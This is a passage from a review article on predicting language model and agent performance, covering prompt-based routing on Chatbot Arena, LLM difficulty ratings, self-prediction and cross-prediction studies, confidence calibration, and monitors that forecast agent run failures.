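*100 instances is all you need* made this comparison. One baseline pooled the results of all the older models as if they came from a single model, so it could learn only which questions are hard in general. Another used only the new model's answers to the 100 reference questions. On familiar kinds of questions, the full method was almost always at least as good as both, so it was worthwhile to combine general difficulty with information about the particular model. But in four of the seven out-of-distribution tests, one or both of the baselines did better, because what the full method had learned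 about differences between models often didn't carry over to new subjects.

Comparing two models on the same question is a cleaner way to isolate such differences, because the question's general difficulty affects both. On the website Chatbot Arena, people enter a prompt, see answers from two models and vote for the better one. The site ranks the models with a formula that works like the Rasch model, but with an opponent in place of the question:

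P(B beats A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(score of B − score of A)))

Each model has one score for all prompts, so the ranking predicts the same winner for a proof as for a poem. In *Prompt-to-Leaderboard*, Frick, Chen and colleagues (2025) made the scores depend on the prompt. They took a language model, replaced its output layer with one that produces a score for each of 130 models, and trained it on up to 1.5 million votes. The resulting predictor ranks the 130 models separately for each prompt without running any of them.

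On 41,507 votes held out of training, the new rankings predicted people's choices much better than the overall ranking did. This improvement was several times as large as the overall ranking's improvement over random guessing. Larger predictors and more training votes both helped. This is good evidence that a predictor can learn which model will do better on a particular prompt.

Frick and colleagues used the predictor as a *router*, a program that sends each prompt to the model with the highest predicted score. In January 2025 they entered it on Chatbot Arena as if it were a single model. It ranked first with a score of 1389, compared with 1364 for the best of the 34 models it could choose from. On the site's scale, a 25-point lead means winning about 54% of direct comparisons, so routing brought a modest gain. In the category where each did worst, the router led the best single model by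 51 points.

Much of this gain may come from recognising the subject of a prompt. The router sent many mathematical prompts to o1 and many creative ones to a Gemini model. The predictor also rated o1-mini far above GPT-4o for arithmetic but well below it for writing a suspenseful horror story. Such differences between subjects are easier to learn than differences between two algebra problems.

People may vote for a well-written wrong answer, so their votes don't always reflect correctness. Frick and colleagues checked for this problem by testing their router on LiveBench, a set of 1,000 questions with objectively correct answers, where it scored higher than any single model in a smaller pool. Guo and colleagues' preference-trained router did not have the same success, but it couldn't see the images in its questions.

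A comparison shows which model is better, but not whether either of them is good enough. Frick and colleagues addressed this with another type of vote, since people on Chatbot Arena can also declare both answers bad. One version of the predictor includes an imaginary "bad" model with a score of 0, and the probability that voters reject both answers is

1 / (1 + exp(score of A) + exp(score of B)).

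The probability is 16% if both models have a score of 1 for a prompt and 58% if both have a score of −1. In this version, a low score for every model indicates that the prompt is hard in general, while a low score for only one model indicates a weakness specific to that model.

### Asking a language model how hard a question is

Studies of exam questions suggest that language models are not good at judging a question's difficulty just by reading it, at least when they are predicting how hard people will find it. A model that could do this well would be convenient because it wouldn't need the graded results that assessors do.

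In *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked 21 models to rate the difficulty of questions from a medical licensing exam, an English reading test and the two parts of the SAT, the American college admission test. The models saw the correct answers. The researchers compared the ratings with difficulty levels measured in real students and found an average rank correlation of only 0.28. GPT-4.1 did best with 0.44, while the newer and more capable GPT-5 reached 0.34. The models agreed with one another more than with the student data, so they largely made the same errors.

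One reason is that people and language models find different questions hard. Li and colleagues fitted the Rasch model to the 21 models' own answers and compared the resulting question difficulties with those for students. The rank correlations ranged from 0.13 for the medical exam to 0.39 for SAT mathematics. Over 90% of the models correctly answered 70% of the third of medical questions that students found hardest. Even a perfect prediction of which questions students find hard would therefore be a poor guide to which ones a language model will get wrong.

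Each model's difficulty ratings were not much better at predicting which questions that model itself had got wrong. The average AUROC was 0.56, and the highest was 0.67, for GPT-5. Li and colleagues interpret this as a lack of self-knowledge, but the models were rating difficulty for students, not their own chance of success. If a model correctly rated a question as hard for students and then got it right, its AUROC would fall.

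More capable models can also be worse at labelling hard questions. In *Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels?*, Wang, Jiao and colleagues (2026) had models label reading and writing questions from a college admission test as easy, medium or hard. GPT-4.1 correctly labelled 43% of the hard questions, GPT-5.4 under 5%, and GPT-5 none. Wang and colleagues suggest that highly capable models don't recognize what students find difficult because the models don't have the same difficulties.

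However, GPT-5 ordered the questions better than it labeled them. Its rank correlation with the true levels was 0.46, compared with 0.60 for GPT-4.1. Much of GPT-5's error was a general shift toward "easy", a calibration problem that should be easier to correct than a bad ordering. In another test, on a much larger set of 1,338 questions, Wang and colleagues told GPT-5 to take the role of a weak student. This instruction alone raised its agreement with the true levels from 0.14 to 0.43, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

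Older models can underrate difficulty too. Tabib and Deedar (2025), in *Toward Trustworthy Difficulty Assessments*, gave GPT-4o 385 programming problems that LeetCode classifies as hard, and it labelled 83% of them easy. But they had removed or reworded the numerical limits in the descriptions, such as the maximum input size. These limits often determine whether a simple solution is fast enough, so part of the error comes from missing information. A classifier trained on LeetCode problems was right 86% of the time, compared with 38% for GPT-4o. That comparison is unfair because the classifier also received the share of users' submissions that succeeded, which measures difficulty almost directly.

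All three studies concern difficulty for people. A strong model that overlooks the obstacles students face might also overlook those a weaker model faces, but none of the studies tests this. The ratings in Shan and colleagues' contest entry did concern AI systems, but they improved the entry's predictions only slightly.

*General Scales* obtained useful predictions by asking GPT-4o to rate how much of each skill and kind of knowledge a question required, with written definitions and examples for every level. The classifier then learned from the target's graded answers how much each demand lowered the target's chance of success. This method still requires thousands of graded answers from each target, but it doesn't depend on GPT-4o's sense of what is difficult, or for whom.

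## Does a model predict itself better than others can?

A target system might have better information about its chance of success than an assessor does, because its internal computations could indicate whether it has the fact or method it needs. *Privileged knowledge* is information about a model's chance of success that only the model has.

If a model has information about its own performance that outside predictors lack, the best forecast has to draw on the model itself, by asking it or by reading its internal state. Otherwise, an evaluator can use whichever predictor is most accurate, and one predictor can cover many target models.

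A model has an advantage in predicting itself only if it does so more accurately than an outsider with the same evidence. Predicting itself fairly well is not enough, because a model that predicts that it will fail at multiplying long numbers may only have learned that language models in general fail at it.

### Two models, one set of records

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) designed such a test, called *cross-prediction*, in *Looking Inward*. They fine-tuned two models on the same records of the first model's behaviour, then had both predict what the first model would do in new situations. If the first model had no information about itself beyond those records, it should have no advantage. They also repeated the test with the roles reversed, to rule out that one model was simply more capable.

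The predictions concerned simple properties of an answer, such as its second character, whether it would be an even number, or whether the model would choose the option that brought more wealth. The models had to predict without reasoning first, so they couldn't write out the answer and inspect it.

| Target | Accuracy when predicting itself | Accuracy of the other model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
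| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 3.1 70B) |

More examples would probably not have closed the gap, because GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama levelled off at about 35% after 10,000 examples. In a second experiment, Binder and colleagues changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. GPT-4o then predicted its new behaviour more accurately than its old behaviour (35.4% against 21.7%), although it had not been trained to predict the new behaviour. Binder and colleagues suggest that a model predicts itself by computing its answer internally and then reading off the property it was asked about. This would explain why the models failed to predict properties of longer outputs, such as the sentiment of a film review they would write.

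These experiments tested predictions of a model's behaviour, such as the second character of its answer, rather than its success on tasks. Whether an answer is correct depends on the world as well as the model. A model trained on bad data might correctly predict that it will name Sydney as the capital of Australia, but wrongly predict that this answer is right.

Even for behaviour, models don't always predict themselves better than other models can. Llama correctly predicted whether it would change its answer under pressure from the user 74.5% of the time, while GPT-4o was right about Llama 76.5% of the time. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) found that two 8-billion-parameter models each predicted changes in the other's behaviour as well as the other did itself. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) also found no consistent advantage for self-prediction, and the predictor's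 general capability mattered at least as much as whether it was predicting itself. In *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), models and an outside analyst, Claude Sonnet 4, received the same records of the models' measured behaviour. The analyst's predictions had a correlation of 0.28 with the models' later behaviour, compared with 0.19 for the models' own predictions.

Some recent evidence, however, suggests that models can predict themselves better than others can. *Me, Myself, and π* (Naphade, Bhargav et al., 2026) tested 11 models without fine-tuning. The tasks included predicting a particular word in the model's own future answer and predicting how it would resolve an ethical dilemma after reasoning about it. On average, models estimated their own output distributions better than other models did (p = 0.021). GPT-5.2's forecast of what it would decide after reasoning was also closer to its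 eventual decision than its immediate choice was.

This test was easier for the self-predicting model than cross-prediction, because the other models had no records of the target to learn from. With such records, they might have predicted the target as well as it predicted itself. Naphade and colleagues also chose tasks with no single correct answer, so their results don't show whether a model can predict its own mistakes.

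An outsider may be able to get some of a model's privileged information by asking the model for it. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that a model's explanation of its own answer helped outside predictors anticipate its behaviour. Explanations from other models that had given the same answer helped less, even when those models were stronger.

### Predicting right and wrong answers

In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2026) applied cross-prediction to correctness. Their largest test used the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU and two models of similar size from different companies, Llama3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B. They fine-tuned each model to predict whether its own answers were correct and, separately, whether the other's were. They ran one version in which the predictor saw only the question, as an assessor does, and another in which it also saw the target's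 full response.

| Target | Predictor | AUROC, question only | AUROC, answer shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-70B | Llama3-70B | 0.747 | 0.788 |
| Llama3-70B | Qwen2.5-72B | 0.753 | 0.875 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Qwen2.5-72B | 0.763 | 0.838 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Llama3-70B | 0.732 | 0.784 |

When both models were shown Llama's answer, Qwen predicted whether it was correct much better than Llama did. This is probably because Qwen can answer more questions correctly (83.5% of MMLU, compared with Llama's 78.3%). A predictor that can produce the right answer only has to compare it with the answer shown. Llama can rarely do this for its own mistakes, because if it could produce the right answer, it would usually have given it.

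Hiding the response removes most of this advantage. Qwen then scored 0.03 higher than Llama at predicting Qwen and 0.01 higher at predicting Llama, so self-prediction was ahead by only about 0.01 on average. Accuracy at predicting Llama was also nearly equal (77.6% for Llama, 78.2% for Qwen), but this is weak evidence because always predicting that Llama would succeed would be right about 78% of the time.

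Fine-tuning might have erased any advantage the models had in predicting themselves, so Xiao and colleagues also compared five smaller models without fine-tuning them. A predictor's strength mattered far more than whether it was predicting itself. Qwen3-8B was the best predictor of all five, with AUROCs ranging from 0.79 for its own answers to 0.84 for Mistral-7B's. Mistral-7B's AUROC for its own answers was 0.63.

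A predictor that doesn't need to be the target can learn from many targets at once. Xiao and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on the graded answers of eight models and compared it with eight predictors trained on one target each. With the answers shown, the shared predictor was right 82.9% of the time on average, against 80.7% for the separate ones, and it was ahead on every target. One target was Qwen3-8B itself, where the shared predictor beat the version trained only on its own record (AUROC 0.867 against 0.835). The main advantage of pooling records is the extra training data, and the shared predictor had eight times as many records as each separate one.

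The shared predictor also worked on models not in its training data. Its AUROC was 0.876 for Phi-3-mini and 0.877 for Qwen3-32B, compared with 0.853 and 0.876 for predictors trained on those models. An evaluator could therefore use it on a new model without first collecting graded answers from that model.

Most of what it learned seems to be how to judge answers. Its accuracy rose by 7 points when it was given the target's chosen option as well as the question, and rose further when it was given the full wording of the response. Xiao and colleagues then trained a version that was given the chosen option but not the target's name. Its accuracy was 76.3%, compared with 78.9% with the name, and its AUROC was almost unchanged. Knowledge of particular models therefore helped only slightly.

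Predictors transferred less well to a new subject than to a new model. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, the predictor trained on MMLU had the same AUROC as one trained on TriviaQA (0.90), but its calibration error was 10.5 points, compared with 2.3. Recalibrating it on 5% of the TriviaQA data reduced the error to 3.1.

### What agreement between models can hide

A model may have privileged knowledge of itself even when an outsider predicts its performance equally well. Models tend to succeed and fail on the same questions, so an outsider can score well by predicting that the target will do what the outsider would do.

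Suppose models A and B are either both right or both wrong on 90 of 100 questions. Both models forecast A's results, and each forecasts 81 of those 90 correctly. On the other ten questions, A's privileged knowledge helps it forecast six results correctly. B gets only four right because its forecasts lean towards its own results, which are the opposite of A's on these questions.

| Forecast of A's results | All 100 questions | 90 with the same outcome | 10 with different outcomes |
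|---|---|---|---|
| By A | 87% | 90% | 60% |
| By B | 85% | 90% | 40% |

A two-point difference on 100 questions could easily be chance, and a researcher would probably conclude that A has no special ability to predict itself. On the ten questions where the predictions disagree, A gets six right and B gets four, a difference of 20 points. A coin toss would get five right on average, so only half of that difference is A's advantage over chance, and the other half comes from B scoring below chance.

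Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, looked for privileged knowledge in this way. They trained *probes*, small classifiers that use a model's internal activity as it reads a question to predict whether the target will answer correctly. One probe used the target's own activity and others used the activity of different models, but all were trained on the target's graded answers. The main targets were three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and any two of them were either both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematics problems.

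On the full question sets, the target's own activity gave no consistent advantage. On the disagreements, it did better for all three models on all three sets of factual questions, but in mathematics other models' activity was at least as informative. Ashuach and colleagues explain that recalling a fact depends on what a particular model has memorised, while the difficulty of a mathematics problem is visible in the problem itself. The factual advantage was absent in the models' early layers and grew in the later ones, which fits this explanation.

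The advantage is small, averaging about 0.02 in AUROC on factual disagreements when Ashuach and colleagues added a larger model, Qwen-3-32B. For TriviaQA, the published differences imply that probes on the target's own activity had AUROCs between about 0.49 and 0.57 on these questions, which is close to chance. Part of the difference probably comes from outside probes doing worse than chance, as B does in the example. The advantage is still evidence that a model's internal states carry information about its own memory, but an evaluator who relied on an outside predictor would lose very little accuracy overall.

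### What models say about their own chances

The probes need access to a model's internal state, which companies rarely give to outsiders, so most users can only ask the model how it will do. In *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, Moran and Whiting (2026) asked 20 models whether they could answer each question in six benchmarks, then tested them on the same questions. They define *individuated metacognition* as a model's ability to judge its own chances on a question, without attempting it, better than general knowledge of what language models find hard would allow.

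Moran and Whiting compared the models in pairs. If one model predicts that it can answer a question and another predicts that it can't, the first should do better on that question. They measured this with a rank correlation, which averaged 0.037 on SQuAD, a set of factual questions, and 0.025 on Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad problems. Even these small values came mostly from differences in overall strength, because a strong model that usually predicts success will appear to predict itself well when paired with a weak model that usually predicts failure. Among models of similar accuracy, the correlation disappeared on every benchmark except MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems.

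When asked whether they could solve a problem, models trained to reason often solved it first and then reported how they had done, so the exception did not reflect self-knowledge. The relation was significant only in pairs of one reasoning model and one non-reasoning model. A forecast made this way can be accurate, but it may take as much computation as solving the problem.

The same thing may explain a strong result in *LLMs Can Predict Failure Risk* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026). OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b estimated its chances on competition mathematics problems before answering, with an AUROC of 0.859. Yang and colleagues used the estimates to decide when one direct attempt was enough and when the model should go on to correct its own work. With this approach, the model solved 78.0% of problems using 45,000 tokens (units of text) per problem. When it chose among the available methods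 directly, it solved 73.8% using 71,300. Self-prediction can therefore be useful even if an outside predictor would do just as well, which this experiment didn't test.

Moran and Whiting did have an outside comparison. For each benchmark, they asked one representative model 20 times per question whether it would answer correctly. They then compared its share of yes answers with the share of all the models that said yes about themselves. The group's share predicted the model's results better in six of seven cases and almost as well in the seventh. For GPT-4o on the competition mathematics problems, the group's AUROC was 0.742 and GPT-4o's own was 0.630. A general sense of what is hard for language models therefore predicted GPT-4o's results better than GPT-4o's statements about itself did.

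But a model's prediction about itself may leave out information it has. A simple classifier counted features of the question and of the model's reasoning about its chances, including words such as "maybe" and "stuck". It beat the model's own yes-or-no predictions on three of the six benchmarks. On legal questions, it had an AUROC of 0.788 for Gemini Flash, compared with 0.474 for Gemini Flash's own predictions. An outsider who can read the reasoning can also use these clues.

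### Knowing the answer is not knowing that it is right

Training can make a model much better at predicting its own accuracy. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, fine-tuned ten small models to predict their accuracy on multiple-choice questions before answering them. On topics held out of training, the average correlation between predicted and actual accuracy was 0.73. Before training, when the models stated their confidence in words, the correlation was 0.04.

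In arithmetic, where the held-out topics resembled the training data, the trained models' predictions tracked actual accuracy. On less familiar questions, such as those from new areas of medicine, they tracked *output consistency*, which measures how strongly a model favours one option. It is 0 if the model gives every option the same probability and 1 if it puts all the probability on one. For Qwen3.5-9B on medical questions, the predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with consistency and 0.81 with accuracy.

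Consistency is a good stand-in for accuracy when a model's firm answers are usually right, but not when the model picks the same wrong option every time, which gives a consistency of 1 and an accuracy of 0. The trained models were badly overconfident on many such questions. Yax and colleagues did not train outsiders on the same records, so their results don't show whether the models had privileged knowledge. But the results suggest how a model could predict its own behaviour well, as in *Looking Inward*, yet have little advantage in predicting its own success. It may have information about which answer it will give and how firmly, but that information doesn't show whether the answer is true.

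### Overconfidence about oneself and about others

Even a model that can tell its likely successes from its likely failures may expect too many successes. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models from three companies to estimate their chances of solving 1,140 Python programming tasks. They switched off reasoning so that the models couldn't solve the tasks first. Every model overestimated its success rate, although most ranked the tasks better than chance. Newer and larger models were generally no better, except in the Claude family, where overconfidence fell as capability rose.

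Experiencing failure helped some models more than others. Barkan and colleagues offered each model nine programming jobs in turn, paying a dollar for success and charging a dollar for failure. They chose the jobs so that the model could do half of them. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to accept about half and made a profit, while GPT-4.1 kept accepting nearly as many and roughly broke even. After nine jobs, all the models still predicted success more than half the time. In longer software repairs, where the models updated their estimates after every step, the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked.

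Later results are similar for command-line tasks. *Blind Spots* (2026) reports that all the models it tested overestimated their success rates, by 13 to 15 points for GLM-5.2 and by 38 to 41 points for the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B. On easy tests, models can underestimate themselves instead. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) found models consistently underconfident on simple science questions and the SAT's English section, but overconfident on logical reasoning. Models' stated confidence seems to change too little with the difficulty of the test, which would explain both errors.

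None of these studies asked the models to forecast another model's success, so they don't show whether the same error affects predictions about others. Xiao and colleagues' untrained models provide a rough comparison. When predicting themselves, Llama3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B had calibration errors of 29 and 27 points. Llama's error was 20 points when it predicted Qwen, and Qwen's was 33 when it predicted Llama. On average, the models were about as badly calibrated about each other as about themselves, but calibration error doesn't show whether they expected too much or too little.

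There is evidence that models are more overconfident about a finished answer when it is presented as their own. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) had models rate their confidence in each of the four options of a multiple-choice question. These ratings should add up to 100%. Depending on the method, they added up to between 198% and 315% when the option appeared as the model's own answer, and to between 135% and 243% when it appeared as the user's.

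That bias may not extend to forecasts. Bansal and colleagues had models predict the effects of changes to machine learning systems. Three of the models had also proposed the changes, and none of the three was noticeably more optimistic about its own ideas than about the others' (the difference was at most 0.03 standard deviations). But a model could judge its ideas fairly and still overrate its ability to carry out a task.

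Evaluators could test this directly by asking several models how likely itself and each of the others is to succeed on the same tasks, then comparing the average forecasts with the actual success rates. Until someone runs this test, evaluators have no good reason to correct for overconfidence by subtracting a fixed amount from one model's forecast of another. It is safer to check the forecast against some of the target model's graded answers, which would also show whether the forecast is too low.

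## Can a model foresee when an agent will fail, and how?

Most of the predictions so far concern single answers. An agent's result is harder to forecast because it depends on many steps. If a task takes 50 steps and the agent gets each one right 99% of the time, it finishes the task 61% of the time. At 98% per step, it finishes only 36% of the time. Real agents can notice a mistake and go back, so this calculation is too pessimistic. But a small error in the estimated success rate per step can still produce a large error in the forecast for the whole run. The scaffold also affects the result, and a predictor may have no record of how well a particular model performs in it.

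The same agent can also succeed at a task on one attempt and fail on the next. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) examined records of two open models that had each attempted 500 software repairs ten times. One model both succeeded and failed on 41% of the tasks, and the other on 35%. A predictor given only the agent and the task cannot distinguish between these attempts, so at best it can give the right success rate for each task.

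### Rating a coding task

Ge and colleagues predicted success rates of this kind on four coding benchmarks: SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Pro, Terminal-Bench 2.0 and GSO. In GSO, agents must make programs run faster, and an agent passes only if its version reaches 95% of the speed of an expert's. The researchers used the Rasch formula, in which the chance of success depends on the agent's ability minus the task's difficulty. They fitted the formula to past results to get a difficulty for each task, then trained a regression model to estimate that difficulty from the task's features. The regression model can also estimate the difficulty of tasks that no agent has tried.

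Language models produce the predictor's features by rating each task. Claude Opus 4.6 reads the problem statement, the tests and the reference solution, and rates the task on written scales. One scale measures how much of the solution the problem statement reveals, from 0 (no hint) to 3 (the full solution). Others cover how much specialist knowledge the task needs, how precisely the problem statement describes the error, and how hard it will be to find the cause. Separately, GPT-5.4 runs as an agent that explores the repository (the project's files) without trying to solve the task, and rates features such as the size of the codebase and how many places the fix is likely to change. The standard predictor uses 15 ratings: ten about the problem statement, three about the repository, and one each about the tests and the solution. Adding embeddings of the task and its solution improved the AUROC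 by at most 0.02.

To describe an agent, Ge and colleagues split its ability into one number for the model and one for the scaffold:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(model ability + scaffold ability − task difficulty)))

For example, Claude Opus 4.6 has an ability of 3.33, and the average GSO task has a difficulty of 2.91. The model's predicted chance of success on such a task is 48% in the scaffold Terminus 2, which has an ability of −0.49, and 77% in ForgeCode, which has an ability of 0.77. The GSO results used the same scaffold for every model, so these predictions rely on the scaffolds' results on other benchmarks. Splitting ability between model and scaffold makes this possible, because two leaderboards often share models or scaffolds even though they rarely list the same combination.

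The formula gives each scaffold a fixed bonus or penalty, whereas Liu and Han found that scaffold effects depended on the model. Ge and colleagues tried letting some models respond more strongly to scaffolds than others, but this did not improve predictions. Their data may contain too little variety to reveal such differences. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, each model appears in only about three scaffolds, and 46 of the 72 scaffolds in the combined data occur just once. Claude Code received one of the lowest scaffold ratings because Claude Opus 4.5 did better in several other scaffolds on Terminal-Bench 2.0. On SWE-bench Pro, however, the same model scored almost ten points higher in Claude Code than in a standardised scaffold, so a single rating may not suit both benchmarks.

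### New tasks, new agents and new benchmarks

Ge and colleagues tested the method by holding out tasks, agents or a whole benchmark. The table shows the AUROC for each test. The baseline is the relevant average success rate, and the ceiling comes from fitting the formula to all the results, including those it then predicts.

| Held out | Benchmark | Baseline | Predictor | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
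| Tasks | SWE-bench Verified | 0.718 | 0.841 | 0.945 |
| Tasks | SWE-bench Pro | 0.656 | 0.763 | 0.918 |
| Tasks | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 0.732 | 0.792 | 0.932 |
| Tasks | GSO | 0.718 | 0.787 | 0.916 |
| Agents | SWE-bench Verified | 0.852 | 0.930 | 0.949 |
| Agents | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 0.839 | 0.923 | 0.935 |
| Whole benchmark | SWE-bench Pro | 0.571 | 0.696 | 0.913 |
| Whole benchmark | GSO | 0.637 | 0.743 | 0.912 |

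For new tasks, the predictor closed between 30% and 54% of the gap between the baseline and the ceiling. Its results for new agents were close to the ceiling, but these agents were only new combinations of a model and a scaffold. The predictor already had data on the model in another scaffold, on the scaffold with another model, and on how hard each task was for other agents. It cannot make predictions for a newly released model that has no results.

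On a new benchmark, the predictor beat the baseline but scored far below the ceiling. Using the ratings alone worked better than combining them with embeddings, and the table shows the ratings-only figures. Ge and colleagues recommend treating such predictions as a rough first estimate until some agents have attempted some of the tasks.

### Predicting before anyone has a solution

The AUROC of 0.841 for new tasks on SWE-bench Verified depends partly on the tests and the reference solution. Someone who asks an agent to fix a new bug usually has only the repository and a description of the problem. The next table shows how the AUROC without embeddings changed as Ge and colleagues gave the raters more material.

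| Benchmark | Problem statement only | Repository added | Tests added | Solution added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 0.786 | 0.797 | 0.833 | 0.845 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 0.718 | 0.735 | 0.748 | 0.750 |
| GSO | 0.710 | 0.713 | 0.728 | 0.774 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 0.789 | 0.796 | 0.797 | 0.799 |

So the realistic figure for SWE-bench Verified before a solution exists is about 0.80. On GSO, the problem statement and repository gave no advantage over the baseline of 0.718. A request to speed up a function probably reveals little about how hard the speed-up will be. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, the problem statement alone was almost as informative as all the information combined. But the prompts also included the benchmark's own difficulty label (easy, medium or hard), which may account for some of the predictor's accuracy.

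*Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (Krsteski and Meyer, 2026) took the same approach on a larger scale, with 5,230 tasks from 17 benchmarks and 497 agents. Its data contain only 1.2 attempts on average per agent-task pair. With so few repeats, the data can show which tasks agents tend to fail, but very little about why the same agent fails a task on one attempt and succeeds on another.

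### Hard tasks and bad runs

Other predictors monitor an agent while it works and estimate whether the current run will fail. An operator could then stop the run to save money, or ask a person for help. Published AUROCs for these predictors are often between 0.85 and 0.94. One predictor, Automata, summarises the agent's actions as movements between a few states. It reached 0.941 on customer service tasks for a telecoms company and 0.799 on coding tasks.

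Ge and colleagues' predictor scored 0.841 on SWE-bench Verified, between those two results, even though it sees nothing of the run. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues therefore suspected that predictors that do see the run might mostly be recognising hard tasks.

An example with two tasks and five runs of each shows how this could happen. Suppose a predictor knows the agent's success rate on each task and assigns that rate to every run:

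| Task | Successes | Failures | Prediction for every run |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 1 | 0.8 |
| B | 1 | 4 | 0.2 |

The five successes and five failures form 25 pairs. In 16 pairs, the success is from task A and the failure is from task B, so the predictor ranks them correctly. In one pair, the success is from task B and the failure is from task A, so the predictor ranks them incorrectly. In the other eight, both runs are of the same task and have the same prediction, so each pair counts as half right. The AUROC is therefore (16 + 4) / 25, or 0.80. But the predictions don't indicate which run of task A will fail. If we count only pairs from the same task, the AUROC is 0.5.

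Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues report an example from the web framework Django. An agent solved one task in nine of ten runs and another in one of ten. Predicting success from the task alone gives an AUROC of 0.90 over the 20 runs.

Pairs of runs from the same task make up a third of the comparisons in the small example but almost none on a real benchmark. With 250 tasks like A and 250 like B, they would make up about 0.13%. The AUROC would still be 0.80, and ranking all of those pairs correctly would raise it by less than 0.001. In the agent records that Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues studied, over 99.93% of comparisons were between runs of different tasks or by different models. A predictor with a published AUROC of 0.90 across many pooled tasks may therefore be unable to tell a successful run of a task from a failed one.

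### What the run itself reveals

To isolate that ability, Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues calculated a *within-task AUROC*, which compares only successes and failures by the same model on the same task. They trained predictors on features of the run so far, such as the length of messages, the number of error words and the variety of tools used. These are the results for about 80,000 coding runs by three Llama 3 models:

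| Predictor | AUROC over all runs | Within-task AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| After 2 turns | 0.644 | 0.517 |
| After 5 turns | 0.686 | 0.543 |
| After 10 turns | 0.722 | 0.599 |
| After 20 turns | 0.746 | 0.653 |
| Success rate on the same task, run not seen | 0.945 | 0.500 |

The predictor in the last row can't be used on a new task because it needs other attempts by the same model. But it shows how high the usual measure can go without any information about the run. In a second set of 67,000 runs, by Qwen3-Coder-480B, the within-task AUROC stayed at about 0.50 through the first 20 turns.

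Even better monitors were close to chance at predicting early which attempts at the same task would fail. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues rebuilt Automata and matched its published result on coding tasks, but after one turn its within-task AUROC was 0.507, where 0.5 is chance. They also ran EarlyEval, a released system for detecting failure early. Its AUROC reached up to 0.72 before the agent had done anything, which can only reflect information about the task. After one step, its within-task AUROC was between 0.49 and 0.52. Probes on the agents' internal activity averaged about 0.51. For one of the two models they probed, the sample was large enough to make a true value of 0.55 or more unlikely, though they could have missed a weaker signal.

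Some earlier results had another flaw. Testing a monitor a quarter of the way through each run reveals the run's total length, which nobody knows while the agent is still working. Automata's AUROC was 0.630 a quarter of the way through, but 0.566 at a fixed turn where it had seen about as much of the run.

The table shows that runs become more informative as they go on. Among runs that lasted at least ten turns, the within-task AUROC rose from 0.509 after one turn to 0.598 after ten, so the improvement isn't only due to easy runs finishing early and dropping out.

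Failures of weaker agents are also easier to spot. On LiveClawBench, a set of agent tasks from ten domains, the within-task AUROC was 0.83 for the weakest of 17 models and below 0.5 for the two strongest. The figures for single models are rough, because all 17 together provide only 1,000 within-task comparisons. But the Llama models show the same pattern, with a within-task AUROC after ten turns of 0.636 for the smallest and 0.569 for the largest.

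### Stopping runs or choosing tasks

Knowing that a task is hard can still save money by helping an operator decide what to attempt. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues simulated this by replaying recorded runs under a fixed token budget. With two million tokens, one of the open models solved 53 tasks when it took all 500 in turn. It solved 167 when they ordered the tasks by how often a different model had solved them, relative to the tokens each task used. If they had used the model's own exact success rates instead, it would have solved 173. Part of the gain comes from knowing each task's average token use, which they took from the model's complete record. An operator wouldn't have that information in advance. The ranking also worked well because the two models tended to succeed on the same tasks, with a correlation of 0.86 between their success rates.

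On 250 tasks with the other open model, a policy of stopping unpromising runs used Automata to decide after five turns whether to continue. It solved 17 to 49 fewer tasks, depending on the budget, than choosing tasks by predicted difficulty, and did no better than taking the tasks in turn. Adding Automata to the difficulty-based policy did not improve it.

A false alarm wastes a run that would have succeeded. Using artificial monitors of known accuracy, Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues estimated that stopping runs would become worthwhile at a within-task AUROC of about 0.84 with a budget of ten million tokens, and 0.93 with five million. Early monitors reached 0.50 to 0.55. The thresholds would differ for other benchmarks and budgets, but the gap is large.

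### Predicting kinds of failure from similar models

A task's difficulty doesn't show what kind of mistake a model will make. One way to predict a model's weaknesses is to look at similar models. *FailureScope* (Saban, 2026) collected 18 models' results on 2,664 questions from six benchmarks, then kept the 1,253 questions that at least one of four leading models had failed. An algorithm sorted these questions into 25 groups, mainly by which models failed them and slightly by their wording. Many of the groups mix questions from different benchmarks.

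Saban then held out one model at a time, rebuilt the groups from the other 17 and predicted which groups the held-out model would mostly fail. Copying the failure rates of the most similar model gave an AUROC of 0.88. Combining the five most similar models gave 0.84, and a majority vote of all the models gave 0.74. The vote reflects which groups are hard for models in general, so its lower score suggests that similar models share weaknesses that others don't have.

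These predictions cover groups of questions and don't identify which questions within a group the model will get wrong. The method finds a new model's nearest relative by comparing patterns of right and wrong answers, so it seems to need some results from the new model first, although Saban suggests that someone could use it to anticipate the model's weaknesses without testing it.

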